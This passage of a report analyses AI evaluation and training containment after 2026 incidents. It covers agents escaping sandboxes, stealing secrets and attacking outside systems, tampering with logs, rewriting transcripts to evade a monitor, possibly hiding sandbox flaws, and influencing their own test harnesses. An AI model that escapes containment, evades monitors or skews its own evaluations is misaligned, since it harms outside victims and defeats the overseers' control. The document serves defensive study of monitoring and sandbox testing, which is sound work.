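| 5% | About 1 in 1,700 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 900 | About 1 in 1,000 |

At 10%, a team would gain more by halving the share of common causes than by buying a third control.

OpenAI's July environment had several shared components whose failure could defeat more than one protection. The package service was supposed to keep agents away from public registries, and the isolation between runs also depended on agents not using it to communicate. Both protections failed once agents could misuse the service. Agents also read 956 secrets from the secrets store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials may be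 able to interfere with the system meant to detect the intrusion.

Two controls are less likely to fail together if they use different software and credentials and if different people configure them. Two firewalls of the same model, managed from one administrator account, share the product's flaws and the administrator's mistakes. OpenAI's separate controls at the sandbox and the cluster are an improvement if they differ in these ways, but a shared login system or configuration tool could still cause both to fail at once.

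The model's own restraint is a different kind of control. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production agent software and system prompt could cut the rate at which models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. A prompt and a firewall complement each other well because they tend to fail for different reasons.

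Many copies of the same model do not complement each other in this way. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. If each agent had independently had even a 1% chance of refusing and raising an alarm, the chance that none did would have been about 0.5% (0.99^533). Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and these agents were also reading one another's messages.

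The formula also treats failures as chance events, but agents search for weaknesses. OpenAI writes that agents facing independent controls must get past all of them "simultaneously", but agents that have broken one control can keep that access while they work on the next. The agents had administrator access to the package service for more than a week before OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. Independent layers protect best when operators notice and repair the first breach before agents get past the second layer.

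OpenAI had a second containment failure in September, after the first round of rebuilding. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a model in training reached the internet through a gap in another supporting service, which looks up network addresses. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for about two and a half hours. If the network boundary and the shutdown had each failed independently in 1 run in 100, both would have failed together in 1 run in 10,000. One case cannot establish the true rate, but it suggests that the controls were less reliable than that or that their failures had a common cause.

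## Logging, monitoring and stopping a run

OpenAI's failed shutdown in September showed that an alert protects nobody until the run stops. Stopping a run requires four steps in order: the infrastructure records the agent's action, a monitor or a person recognises it as out of scope, a warning reaches someone with the authority to act, and that person or an automatic control ends the run. If each step independently works 90% of the time, all four work 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. Perfect logging would raise that only to 0.9³ = 73%.

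Recording was the most dependable step in the 2026 incidents. The harness usually stores the transcript outside the sandbox, where an agent cannot easily rewrite it. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to tamper with their message logs to hide cheating from automated graders, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

Violations are hard to recognize, especially in security tests. An agent in a capture-the-flag task is supposed to scan and attack machines, but a command that is legitimate against the practice target would be an intrusion on anyone else's machine. A monitor can't tell the two apart without information about the scope of the exercise. Some violations become visible only over many steps. For its long-running models, OpenAI built a monitor that examines each session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user.

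Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews activity after it has happened, from interventions that block an action. Only blocking can prevent harm, but a blocking monitor has to assess each action before the harness carries it out, without knowing what comes next, and its mistakes interrupt legitimate work. A reviewer working afterwards can take time and use the whole transcript, which helps with finding victims and repairing the environment. Before the summer, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

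### How long detection took

| Case (2026) | From first activity to detection | From detection to stopping |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model in training, September | Within 15 minutes | Over two hours |
| UK AISI cyber range, 25–28 July | About three days | About one hour |
| OpenAI agents back online, 8 July | 11 days to the decisive alert | Five and a half hours until responders began stopping runs |
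| False police tip from a Claude model, July | About two months to detect and report | Too late to stop |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | About seven months | Too late to stop |

UK AISI's one-hour response reflects a good stopping procedure. It reports that its staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes of the alert, then stopped all related evaluations, disabled internal access to the most capable models and isolated the machines. The three days before the alert are less reassuring, because no monitor was checking whether the agents kept to their task. The alert came from a general security tool that detected data leaving through an anonymity network.

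Anthropic's seven months say little about the speed of any monitor, because the company found its incidents by searching old transcripts.

Each harmful run in Anthropic's cases involved at least 10 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had time to act, but it would have needed to act quickly once the agent left the simulation. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent began attacking the real company at about action 1,816 and had downloaded all the users' email addresses by action 1,861. A monitor that checked the run every hundred actions could have detected the attack only after the download.

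### OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI had warning signs about 54 days before its decisive alert on 19 July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board in the package service and noticed cases of disallowed internet access. The activity continued for another month.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face, and both uses of the package service were central to the attack.

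OpenAI does not explain that advice. One plausible reason is that responders find attack-like activity less alarming once they know it comes from a hacking test, since in ordinary security work tracing an alert to an authorised exercise often resolves it. Here the exercise was the source of the danger, and responders needed to check whether the agents were still inside it.

Another alert followed on 5 July, after the package service failed. This time responders discovered the agents' administrator access and shut the service down. But the leaders of detection and response still did not know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

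The alert about unusual account activity came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read the 956 secrets (14:43), took control of a server outside their container (15:59) and created a new administrator account (16:48), all of which an immediate stop would have prevented.

On each of these dates, the systems had recorded enough for people to notice something wrong. In May and June, the activity continued after people noticed it. In July, they stopped it but restarted the evaluations without understanding what had happened. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

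### When people dismiss correct flags

Anthropic had a related problem with its training environments. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one the automated monitors flagged. Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed a flag as a false positive, and the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. These flags concerned broken or cheatable training tasks, not attacks in progress, but reviewers of security alerts face the same difficulty when genuine cases are rare.

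If 100 of 100,000 runs contain a real violation, a monitor that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs will flag 95 runs correctly and 1,998 incorrectly. Fewer than one flag in twenty is correct, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right more than 95% of the time but would miss every violation.

Developers deal with this by adding a second, more careful stage. If the second stage keeps 90% of the real violations and 5% of the false alarms, about 86 real and 100 false flags remain, so nearly half of the flags people see are correct. But the system then misses about 14 violations instead of 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first stage of its search of 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, people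 would have needed about 770,000 hours to read them.

### Three monitors on the same incidents

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors over the transcripts of its first three incidents. One was the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an action before Claude carries it out and can block it. Another, part of the offline monitoring described in the risk report, reviews transcripts afterwards. The company also tested the live monitors it had built since the incidents.

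| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-mode classifier | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged the incident |
| New live monitors | Caught it | Caught it | Caught it |

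The offline monitor did worst on the incident that worries Anthropic most. It caught the research model's run, but it would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed and described the harm itself. Anthropic plans to make the monitor more robust and is running an additional classifier on its internal use in the meantime.

The auto-mode classifier would have blocked most of Mythos 5's actions but few of the research model's, while the offline monitor had the opposite result. Using both would therefore have covered more of these three incidents than slightly improving either one, but three cases are too few to estimate how often both would fail together.

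Models also respond differently when an action is blocked. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, whereas Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. Claude Code asks the user what to do after three blocks in a row, but an unattended evaluation may have nobody to ask. In such evaluations, ending the run is safer than blocking one action and letting the agent continue.

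The new live monitors have the best results, but Anthropic built them after it knew about the incidents. Catching those incidents is a minimum requirement and only weak evidence that the monitors would catch behaviour nobody has seen yet.

Testers cannot simply switch the production classifiers back on for cyber evaluations, because the exercises require attacks. Anthropic's cyber classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript, during the instructions, and flagged more than 40% of the turns in every run. A monitor for cyber evaluations has to permit attacks on the target and stop attacks on anything else.

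### Live classifiers and the 30-minute rule

By the end of August, Anthropic had deployed a classifier to detect aggressive probing of the test environment, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay between recognising a violation and deciding to stop.

Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each run continuously. The monitor must cover the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and the evaluator must give it the scope of the exercise. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Supplying the scope addresses a problem OpenAI's responders may have had in June, when they knew which evaluation the scanning came from but treated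 it as tolerable.

If a model loses reward whenever such a classifier ends its task during training, it could learn to avoid detection instead of staying within bounds. Anthropic modified the training version to avoid that incentive. At the end of August, some high-risk training environments were still paused, pending staff review or deployment of an updated classifier.

OpenAI relies more on people to decide whether to stop a run. Its new system begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false,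 OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule changes what responders have to prove. On 27 June, they investigated a real alert and concluded that the run could continue. Under the new rule, confirming that the activity was real would have been a reason to pause the run, if the system had classed the activity as a critical boundary violation. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the secrets.

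An hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause, even if OpenAI meets both targets. That is much better than in July, but an agent can do a lot in an hour. OpenAI is also working on tools to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to a page, and to halt every run of a given evaluation or type of agent at once. It is writing down who has the authority to pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because on 7 July the people who allowed evaluations to resume lacked information that their own responders had.

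The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and frontier training runs. For Astra, monitoring covers all tool use. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place.

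OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may well be true, but the company revised the monitoring after learning about the attack. It had also received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue, so the rule for stopping a run probably matters more than the extra day of warning.

Automatic stops affect scores as well. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000 and ends the run each time. A run of 50 actions has about a 0.5% chance of a false stop, and a run of 500 actions has about a 5% chance. Hard tasks tend to need longer runs, so false stops, like crashes, end more of them. Testers should record a run that the monitor ended as a separate outcome and have someone check whether the stop was justified. Counting every such run as a failure would understate what the model can do,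 and repeating stopped runs until one finishes without a flag would hide the behaviour the monitor had found.

### Tools for reading transcripts

Live monitors will miss some violations, so evaluators still need to read transcripts afterwards. Hamin and Edelman explain that CAISI built its AI reviewers because it had too many transcripts to read by hand. Evaluators can now use ready-made tools like Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, which searches transcripts with language models or fixed text patterns for problems such as refusals and misconfigured environments. It also lets users estimate how often a scanner is wrong by comparing its results with human-labelled examples.

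Even with a scanner's label, a reviewer still has a long transcript to understand. In October, UK AISI's *Transect* (2026) introduced an open-source tool, built on Inspect Scout, that turns one transcript into an interactive report. A single timeline shows the recorded events, token use, any sub-agents' work and a model's labels for the agent's behaviour. A reviewer can click a label to see the passage behind it. The institute stresses this link because the labelling models can be wrong or misleading.

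In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tried the tool on an evaluation of AI research skills that had generated almost 13 million tokens. Reading all of it would take about 650 hours, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. The report showed, as a final score would not have, that the agents had spent most of their effort on operational work and writing the manuscript, with little sign of a sustained hypothesis-forming stage.

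Pilditch and colleagues also warn that analysts who use a model to interpret transcripts must make many choices, including which model to use and which behaviours to look for. Two teams could read the same run and reach different conclusions. Transect stores the task's context and the list of behaviours in a reusable file, so that others can repeat the analysis or see where it differed. This helps with investigations and with checking scores, but Transect does not stop a run, so an institute that relied on it alone would still learn about an attack too late.

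### METR's doubts

Outsiders have seen little evidence of how well developers' monitoring works. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

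The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers cannot judge these examples, but Anthropic's own tests support the reviewers' view, since the offline monitor that would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident is part of the system the risk report describes.

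Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, did not test the monitors themselves, and call their assessment relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR said on 22 October that its pilot exercise to stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring had uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). About two months earlier, OpenAI had described its expanded monitoring and restarted its largest training run.

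## Infrastructure code written quickly or by AI

Developers write monitors at the same fast pace as the rest of their infrastructure. The most detailed public account of how that pace affects quality is Anthropic's, about its training environments. A training environment is built much like an evaluation task. It gives the model a prompt, tools and a sandbox, and a grader turns the result into a reward. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it was vetting them.

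### The April freeze

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Engineers overhauled the software that runs them and introduced a specification that every environment and reward now has to meet. The people responsible for each environment tested and fixed it during the pause. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before returning to training.

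During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems included rewards that a model could earn by cheating, broken tasks and misconfigurations. These environments were already in use, so earlier reviews had either missed the faults or failed to remove them. The true rate may be higher, since Anthropic says it does not detect every flawed environment. It has not published the number of environments or said how many of the faults were serious.

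Such faults can change what a model learns. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that had never mentioned one. In a later experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several released models. All 80 environments allowed cheating, while only about one in ten has a fault in a production mix, so the effect on production models was probably much weaker.

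### Accidental training on reasoning

One reason for the freeze was that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning. Anthropic wants the software that computes rewards to ignore the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If the software reads that reasoning, training can favour reasoning that scores well, and the model may learn to hide its real reasoning. Monitors and investigators then lose some of the evidence they depend on.

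In its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to reward code in about 8% of training episodes. The affected environments covered office tasks, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations and found other problems that it blamed on "messy code accumulating over time".

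Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, only to discover more. The AI blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes this admission from the company's August report, along with new estimates of how many episodes with exposed reasoning went into training:

| Model | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
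| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures are lower bounds because they count only exposed episodes that Anthropic then trained on. That may be why the figure for Mythos Preview is below April's 8%.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic could have caught the error with little effort by having someone inspect 100 random examples of what the reward code received. An error that affects 8% of episodes has a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92^100) of appearing at least once in 100 random examples. But an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

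For rare leaks, Redwood proposes an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a stored run and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that building a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood says it is speculating about how Anthropic works internally. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely heavily on readable reasoning in its safety case, so the company may have guarded it less carefully than other things.

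### Faults that raise no error

The August report describes other mistakes that left the software running normally. According to passages thezvi quotes, engineers prepared training data meant to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour, but a bug made the data teach the bad behaviour as well. Anthropic noticed and restarted the training from an earlier point. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of the training data had not worked for several model generations. A wrong "internal use" label let about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors bypass the biological weapons filters over almost a year.

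A more visible failure came to light sooner. An unmonitored agent in a computing cluster with sensitive resources deleted a number of other jobs, and Anthropic detected it and shut it down. Faults in evaluation software tend to be harder to notice, because a broken grader still produces a score and a sandbox with an open network still runs its tasks.

### Models that work on their own tests

AI now writes most of the code at some developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this overstates the gain in productivity. These figures cover the whole company, and Anthropic has not published a separate share for evaluation software.

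Developers also use models to work on the software that tests those models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* describes a similar practice, with the team using early versions of the model to debug its training and diagnose its test results. OpenAI presented this as an achievement, while Anthropic also presented it as a risk. The academic paper *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) used coding agents to help write its benchmark for coding agents, then reviewed and tested the code.

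One worry about this practice is that nobody has properly read the code. Anthropic warns in its system card that teams in a hurry "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". If an engineer merges eight times as much code but has no more time to read it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Another worry is that a model repairing a harness may do what it was asked and still break something nobody mentioned, such as the configuration line that blocks network access.

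The other worry is that a model could influence its own test. A model with goals its developers did not intend could weaken a check or make a dangerous result look like a harness error. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it believed its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals and had found no evidence of such goals in the model. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum essay, objects that this reasoning is circular, since Anthropic was relying partly on tests that the model had helped to debug. The objection is serious, but the reasoning is not entirely circular. Anthropic also consulted outside testers, and a tester with its own harness does not depend on code that the model has edited.

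A model that debugs its own test harness can bias the score without any hidden goal. People usually start debugging because a run failed, so they find faults that lower the score more often than faults that raise it. Suppose a harness has ten faults that each take one point off the score and ten that each add one, so the errors cancel out. If the model repairs eight of the faults that lower its score and only two of those that raise it, the score will be six points too high, even though every repair was correct. Human engineers can make the same mistake, but a model can make many more repairs before a deadline. Looking for faults in successful runs as well as failed ones would reduce the bias.

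Anthropic's risk reports focus on deliberate harm. In its February report on sabotage risk, Anthropic judged the overall risk from Opus 4.6's own actions "very low but not negligible". The August report's section on misalignment explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, according to thezvi, who objects that much of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was incidental. The omission matters for evaluation software because an accidental fault can distort a safety test as badly as a deliberate one.

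### Defect rates in AI-written code

Researchers have measured the quality of AI-written code in public software projects, though not in evaluation harnesses. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, 2026) used static analysis, which inspects code without executing it, to check code before and after about 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 projects. Of the AI-introduced problems that the study could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. This figure measures how many problems persist, so it does not settle whether human programmers would have introduced fewer.

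Studies directly comparing AI-written code with human-written code have reached different results. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) cites a study by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, that found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code across 470 proposed changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 33,596 proposed changes by five commercial agents with 4,027 by people in the same projects over the same period. The researchers followed each merged change for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people.

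The most favourable evidence for AI comes from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories. Claude Code's changes came immediately before a human bug fix in the same file 0.33 times as often as their share of all changes would predict. The figure was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. If AI code caused more bugs, these figures should be above 1.

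This measure is indirect, because the last change before a fix did not necessarily cause the bug. It also misses bugs that agents fixed themselves. There could be many of these, since 55.4% of Claude Code's changes contained words associated with bug fixing, about a third higher than the human rate in the same projects. Still, the census is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI-written code is generally much worse than human code.

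The amount of code may matter more than its quality per line. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a code-quality tool to check merged bug fixes written by AI agents. OpenAI's Codex had introduced 456 issues and Claude Code 69, mostly because Codex had made more of the fixes. After adjusting for the amount of code changed, the study found no statistically significant difference between the agents, although Cursor's median was higher.

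If engineers merge eight times as much code and the number of defects per line stays the same, there will be eight times as many defects. If reviewers caught none before, they would now have to catch seven-eighths of them to keep the number that get through from rising. The total number of defects could rise even if the number per line fell.

These studies also miss some of the faults that matter most in evaluation software. Static analysis looks for known bad patterns in code, so it can miss a valid configuration file that gives a sandbox internet access. Only someone who knows the sandbox was supposed to be closed can see the fault.

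### AI as a reviewer

AI can also read code that people have no time to read. Anthropic automatically reviews infrastructure changes before they merge, and a Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes across its codebase. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have kept about a third of the bugs that caused incidents on its chat service, claude.ai, from being released. Skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is useful. But if review removed a third of all defects while the amount of code grew eightfold, about 5.3 times as many defects would still get through as before (8 × 2/3).

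Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the customer version of its code review system, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and then try to rule out false alarms. After Anthropic introduced the system internally, the share of its code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person still has to approve each change. The post advertises a product and does not give the share of comments that were correct.

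In one example, the reviewer flagged a change that would have broken a service's login checks, and the engineer later said they would have missed the problem. In another, it found that an older bug in adjacent code had been silently wiping a store of encryption keys. A review costs about $15 to $25 on average.

AI auditors can also examine the tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) points out that complex environments leave more room for harness bugs and overly narrow tests, and that the benchmarks in large evaluation collections tend to be assumed trustworthy. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro suggests that AI can do much of this work but may miss some faults, since researchers working with AI agents judged fewer tasks broken than the human engineers did.

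AI reviewers are probably better at catching accidents than deliberate sabotage. Anthropic took transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious. With one attempt each, none scored below the monitor's threshold for severe cheating. When the model had up to ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% did. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. But a model that repeatedly submits code to an automated reviewer and reads its comments would be in a similar position. Using a different model as the reviewer would help, since copies of one model tend to miss the same problems.

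### No incident traced to AI-written code

Public accounts of the 2026 containment incidents attribute them to misconfigurations, a faulty prompt and flaws in a commercial package service. None names AI-written code as a cause. In its account of its spring problems, Anthropic blames misconfigurations and messy code but doesn't say who or what wrote them.

This is weak evidence that AI-written code is safe, because the accounts generally omit whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code or setting. Developers could find out in many cases, since Anthropic already tracks how much of its merged code Claude writes. Their incident reports could include who or what wrote the faulty line, who reviewed it and whether an automated reviewer passed it.

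## Testing the harness and the sandbox

Testers can check evaluation software by running it on cases where they already know the right outcome. A sensible order is to test the grader first, then the network boundary and the emergency stop. Attempts to break out of the sandbox come last, because asking a model to escape from a sandbox with an open connection could cause a real incident.

### Runs with a known result

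Two checks can be run without a model. An agent that does nothing should fail every task, and each task's stored reference solution should pass. The first check would have revealed faulty scoring in the airline section of τ-bench, where a do-nothing agent scored 38%. The second is also the simplest way to confirm that a task can be solved.

A task can pass both checks and still have a bad grader. In SWE-bench Verified, the test that required the name `get_annotation` accepts the reference fix because that fix uses the name. To find an overly strict test, engineers need to run it on another correct solution, written by someone who has not seen the reference. To find a weak test, they can use mutation testing, which means planting a small error in the reference solution and checking whether the grader rejects it. If the grader passes 3 of 20 faulty copies, it misses roughly 15% of errors of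 that kind, though agents may make kinds of errors that the engineers did not think to plant.

| Known run | Right verdict | Fault behind a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does nothing | Fail | Grader accepts empty work |
| Reference solution | Pass | Broken environment or limits too tight |
| Correct solution by another method | Pass | Tests too strict |
| Reference solution with a planted error | Fail | Tests too weak |
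| Right answer by a forbidden shortcut | Fail | Grader checks only the answer |

OpenAI's version of ExploitGym would have failed the shortcut check, since its grader accepted any correct flag.

Testers should also check whether repeated runs agree, testing the agent and the grader separately. Agents vary from run to run because models generate text partly at random. A grader made of ordinary code should give the same verdict every time, so testers can store one finished run, grade it repeatedly and investigate any disagreement. If the grader is a language model, some verdicts will change, and the share that do shows how much noise the grader adds to the score.

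Evaluators should also run the reference solution more than once. If a slow-starting service makes a task fail 5% of the time, one run has a 5% chance of revealing the problem, while 20 runs have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20). These tests should use the same machines as the real evaluation and run as many tasks at once, because memory shortages and rate limits may appear only under full load.

Testers can check how the harness calculates the final score by giving it invented results that include some crashes. The score should equal the one they get by applying their stated rule for counting crashed runs.

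### Checking the boundary before a run

The easiest way to start checking isolation is to inspect the configuration, including where the credentials are. Anthropic wants the keys to the model's API kept outside the environment, so that an agent that takes over its sandbox doesn't also get the keys. The next step is to try the forbidden connections from inside the sandbox.

Those attempts have to cover internal services as well as outside addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the agent in OpenAI's September breach was working on an information-search task and used an internal service to send queries to a public chatbot.

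Testers can look for such gaps by listing everything a sandbox can reach and comparing the list with what the operators approved. If it includes a service nobody approved, the run should not start. Approved services, such as OpenAI's package service, need their own tests.

From time to time, testers should also open a connection on purpose in an unused environment and confirm that the check reports it.

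These tests have to be repeated after every change, including repairs. After OpenAI repaired its package service in early July, agents escaped through a separate flaw in it, according to OpenAI's technical report. A retest of the repaired flaw would probably have passed. To find the other flaw, OpenAI would have had to test whether an agent could still get online by any means.

### Rehearsing the emergency stop

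*Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian government's November 2026 guidance, tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. It counts monitoring and workflows as part of the testing harness, along with tools and controls, so by its definition a harness is only partly tested if nobody has tried its emergency shutdown procedures.

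A rehearsal could have found the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before the September breach. In a rehearsal, a harmless script takes a forbidden action, such as contacting a decoy address that the testers own, and staff measure how long it takes for the alert to arrive, for someone to decide what to do, and for the last process to end.

The rehearsal should continue after the sandbox stops. In July, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts and copied credentials that would have kept working after any single run ended. The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and operators can use the rehearsal to check that revoking a credential cuts off access.

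The people who respond to alerts need practice as much as the software needs testing. A useful drill would send them an alert without warning and check whether they stop the run. The alert would be as ambiguous as the one in June after which OpenAI's staff let a run continue.

Some rehearsals should take place at weekends. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday, as did the September breach. The decisive alert on 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC, which was 5:03 on Sunday morning at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The timing of these four cases may be a coincidence, but agents run through the weekend, so a stopping procedure has to work then too.

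A few successful rehearsals are weak evidence that an emergency stop works. A stop that fails one time in five would still pass ten rehearsals in a row about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Ending some ordinary runs with the emergency stop instead of the normal shutdown would test it hundreds of times with little extra work. These tests would not reproduce the conditions of a real emergency, when an agent may have overloaded or tampered with the systems that carry out the stop.

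### Using models to attack the sandbox

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find unknown flaws and repair them. Human specialists can do this, but developers increasingly give the job to their own models, which can work in parallel for days.

Anthropic asks its outside testers to test the sandbox with the model they are about to evaluate. The model first analyses the sandbox's configuration without attacking anything. The testers then tell it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. They supervise closely and keep the environment off the internet, ideally inside another sandbox. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length before the first run.

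The model under test is a good choice for attacking the sandbox because it has the same abilities as the agents the sandbox must contain. If a weaker model failed to escape, those agents might still succeed. But the model under test could find a flaw and not report it, leaving itself a way to escape later. Testers can reduce this risk by also using a different model or human specialists, and by checking for escapes independently. They might place a secret file just outside the sandbox and monitor whether anything reads it.

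Anthropic has also used its own models to probe the sandboxes for its training and evaluation work since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. After the summer's incidents, it moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and assigned pre-release models to try to escape the software that runs its virtual machines. Its August post gives no results from these exercises. Anthropic found the misconfigurations it reported by searching transcripts of ordinary evaluations, in which models may not have been trying to get out. The absence of sandbox escapes in those transcripts is therefore weaker evidence that the sandboxes are secure than a failed red-team attack would be.

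Testing a sandbox without internet access protects outsiders if the model escapes, but it can also hide the most important flaws, because a path to the internet is hard to find when the connection at the far end is missing. A decoy server outside the sandbox can partly solve this by standing in for the internet. The decoy has to be behind the same supporting services as the real connection, or the test will miss flaws in those services.

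Red-team transcripts also need protection, because a transcript of a successful escape shows how to repeat it. If it ended up in training data, or in a shared service that later agents could read, it would teach models how to escape. Developers can reduce this risk by fixing each flaw quickly and keeping the transcripts out of both places.

### OpenAI's red-teaming exercise

OpenAI red-teamed its research environments during its two-week summer pause and announced stronger controls on 18 August. The breach followed on 20 September. Kahn notes that it was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since that announcement, and concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. OpenAI described the cause as a gap in its network restrictions. The red team may have missed the gap, which would call for a more skilled red team. It may never have tested that service, which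 would call for a wider scope. Or a later change may have created the gap, which would call for more frequent tests.

OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models until it could confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. OpenAI published its account of the exercise on 23 October.

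Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the attackers were OpenAI's strongest models, including the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber. They were told to escape their isolated environments, use services without permission, and contact agents that were supposed to be separate from them. The exercise consumed hundreds of billions of tokens, according to Kitson.

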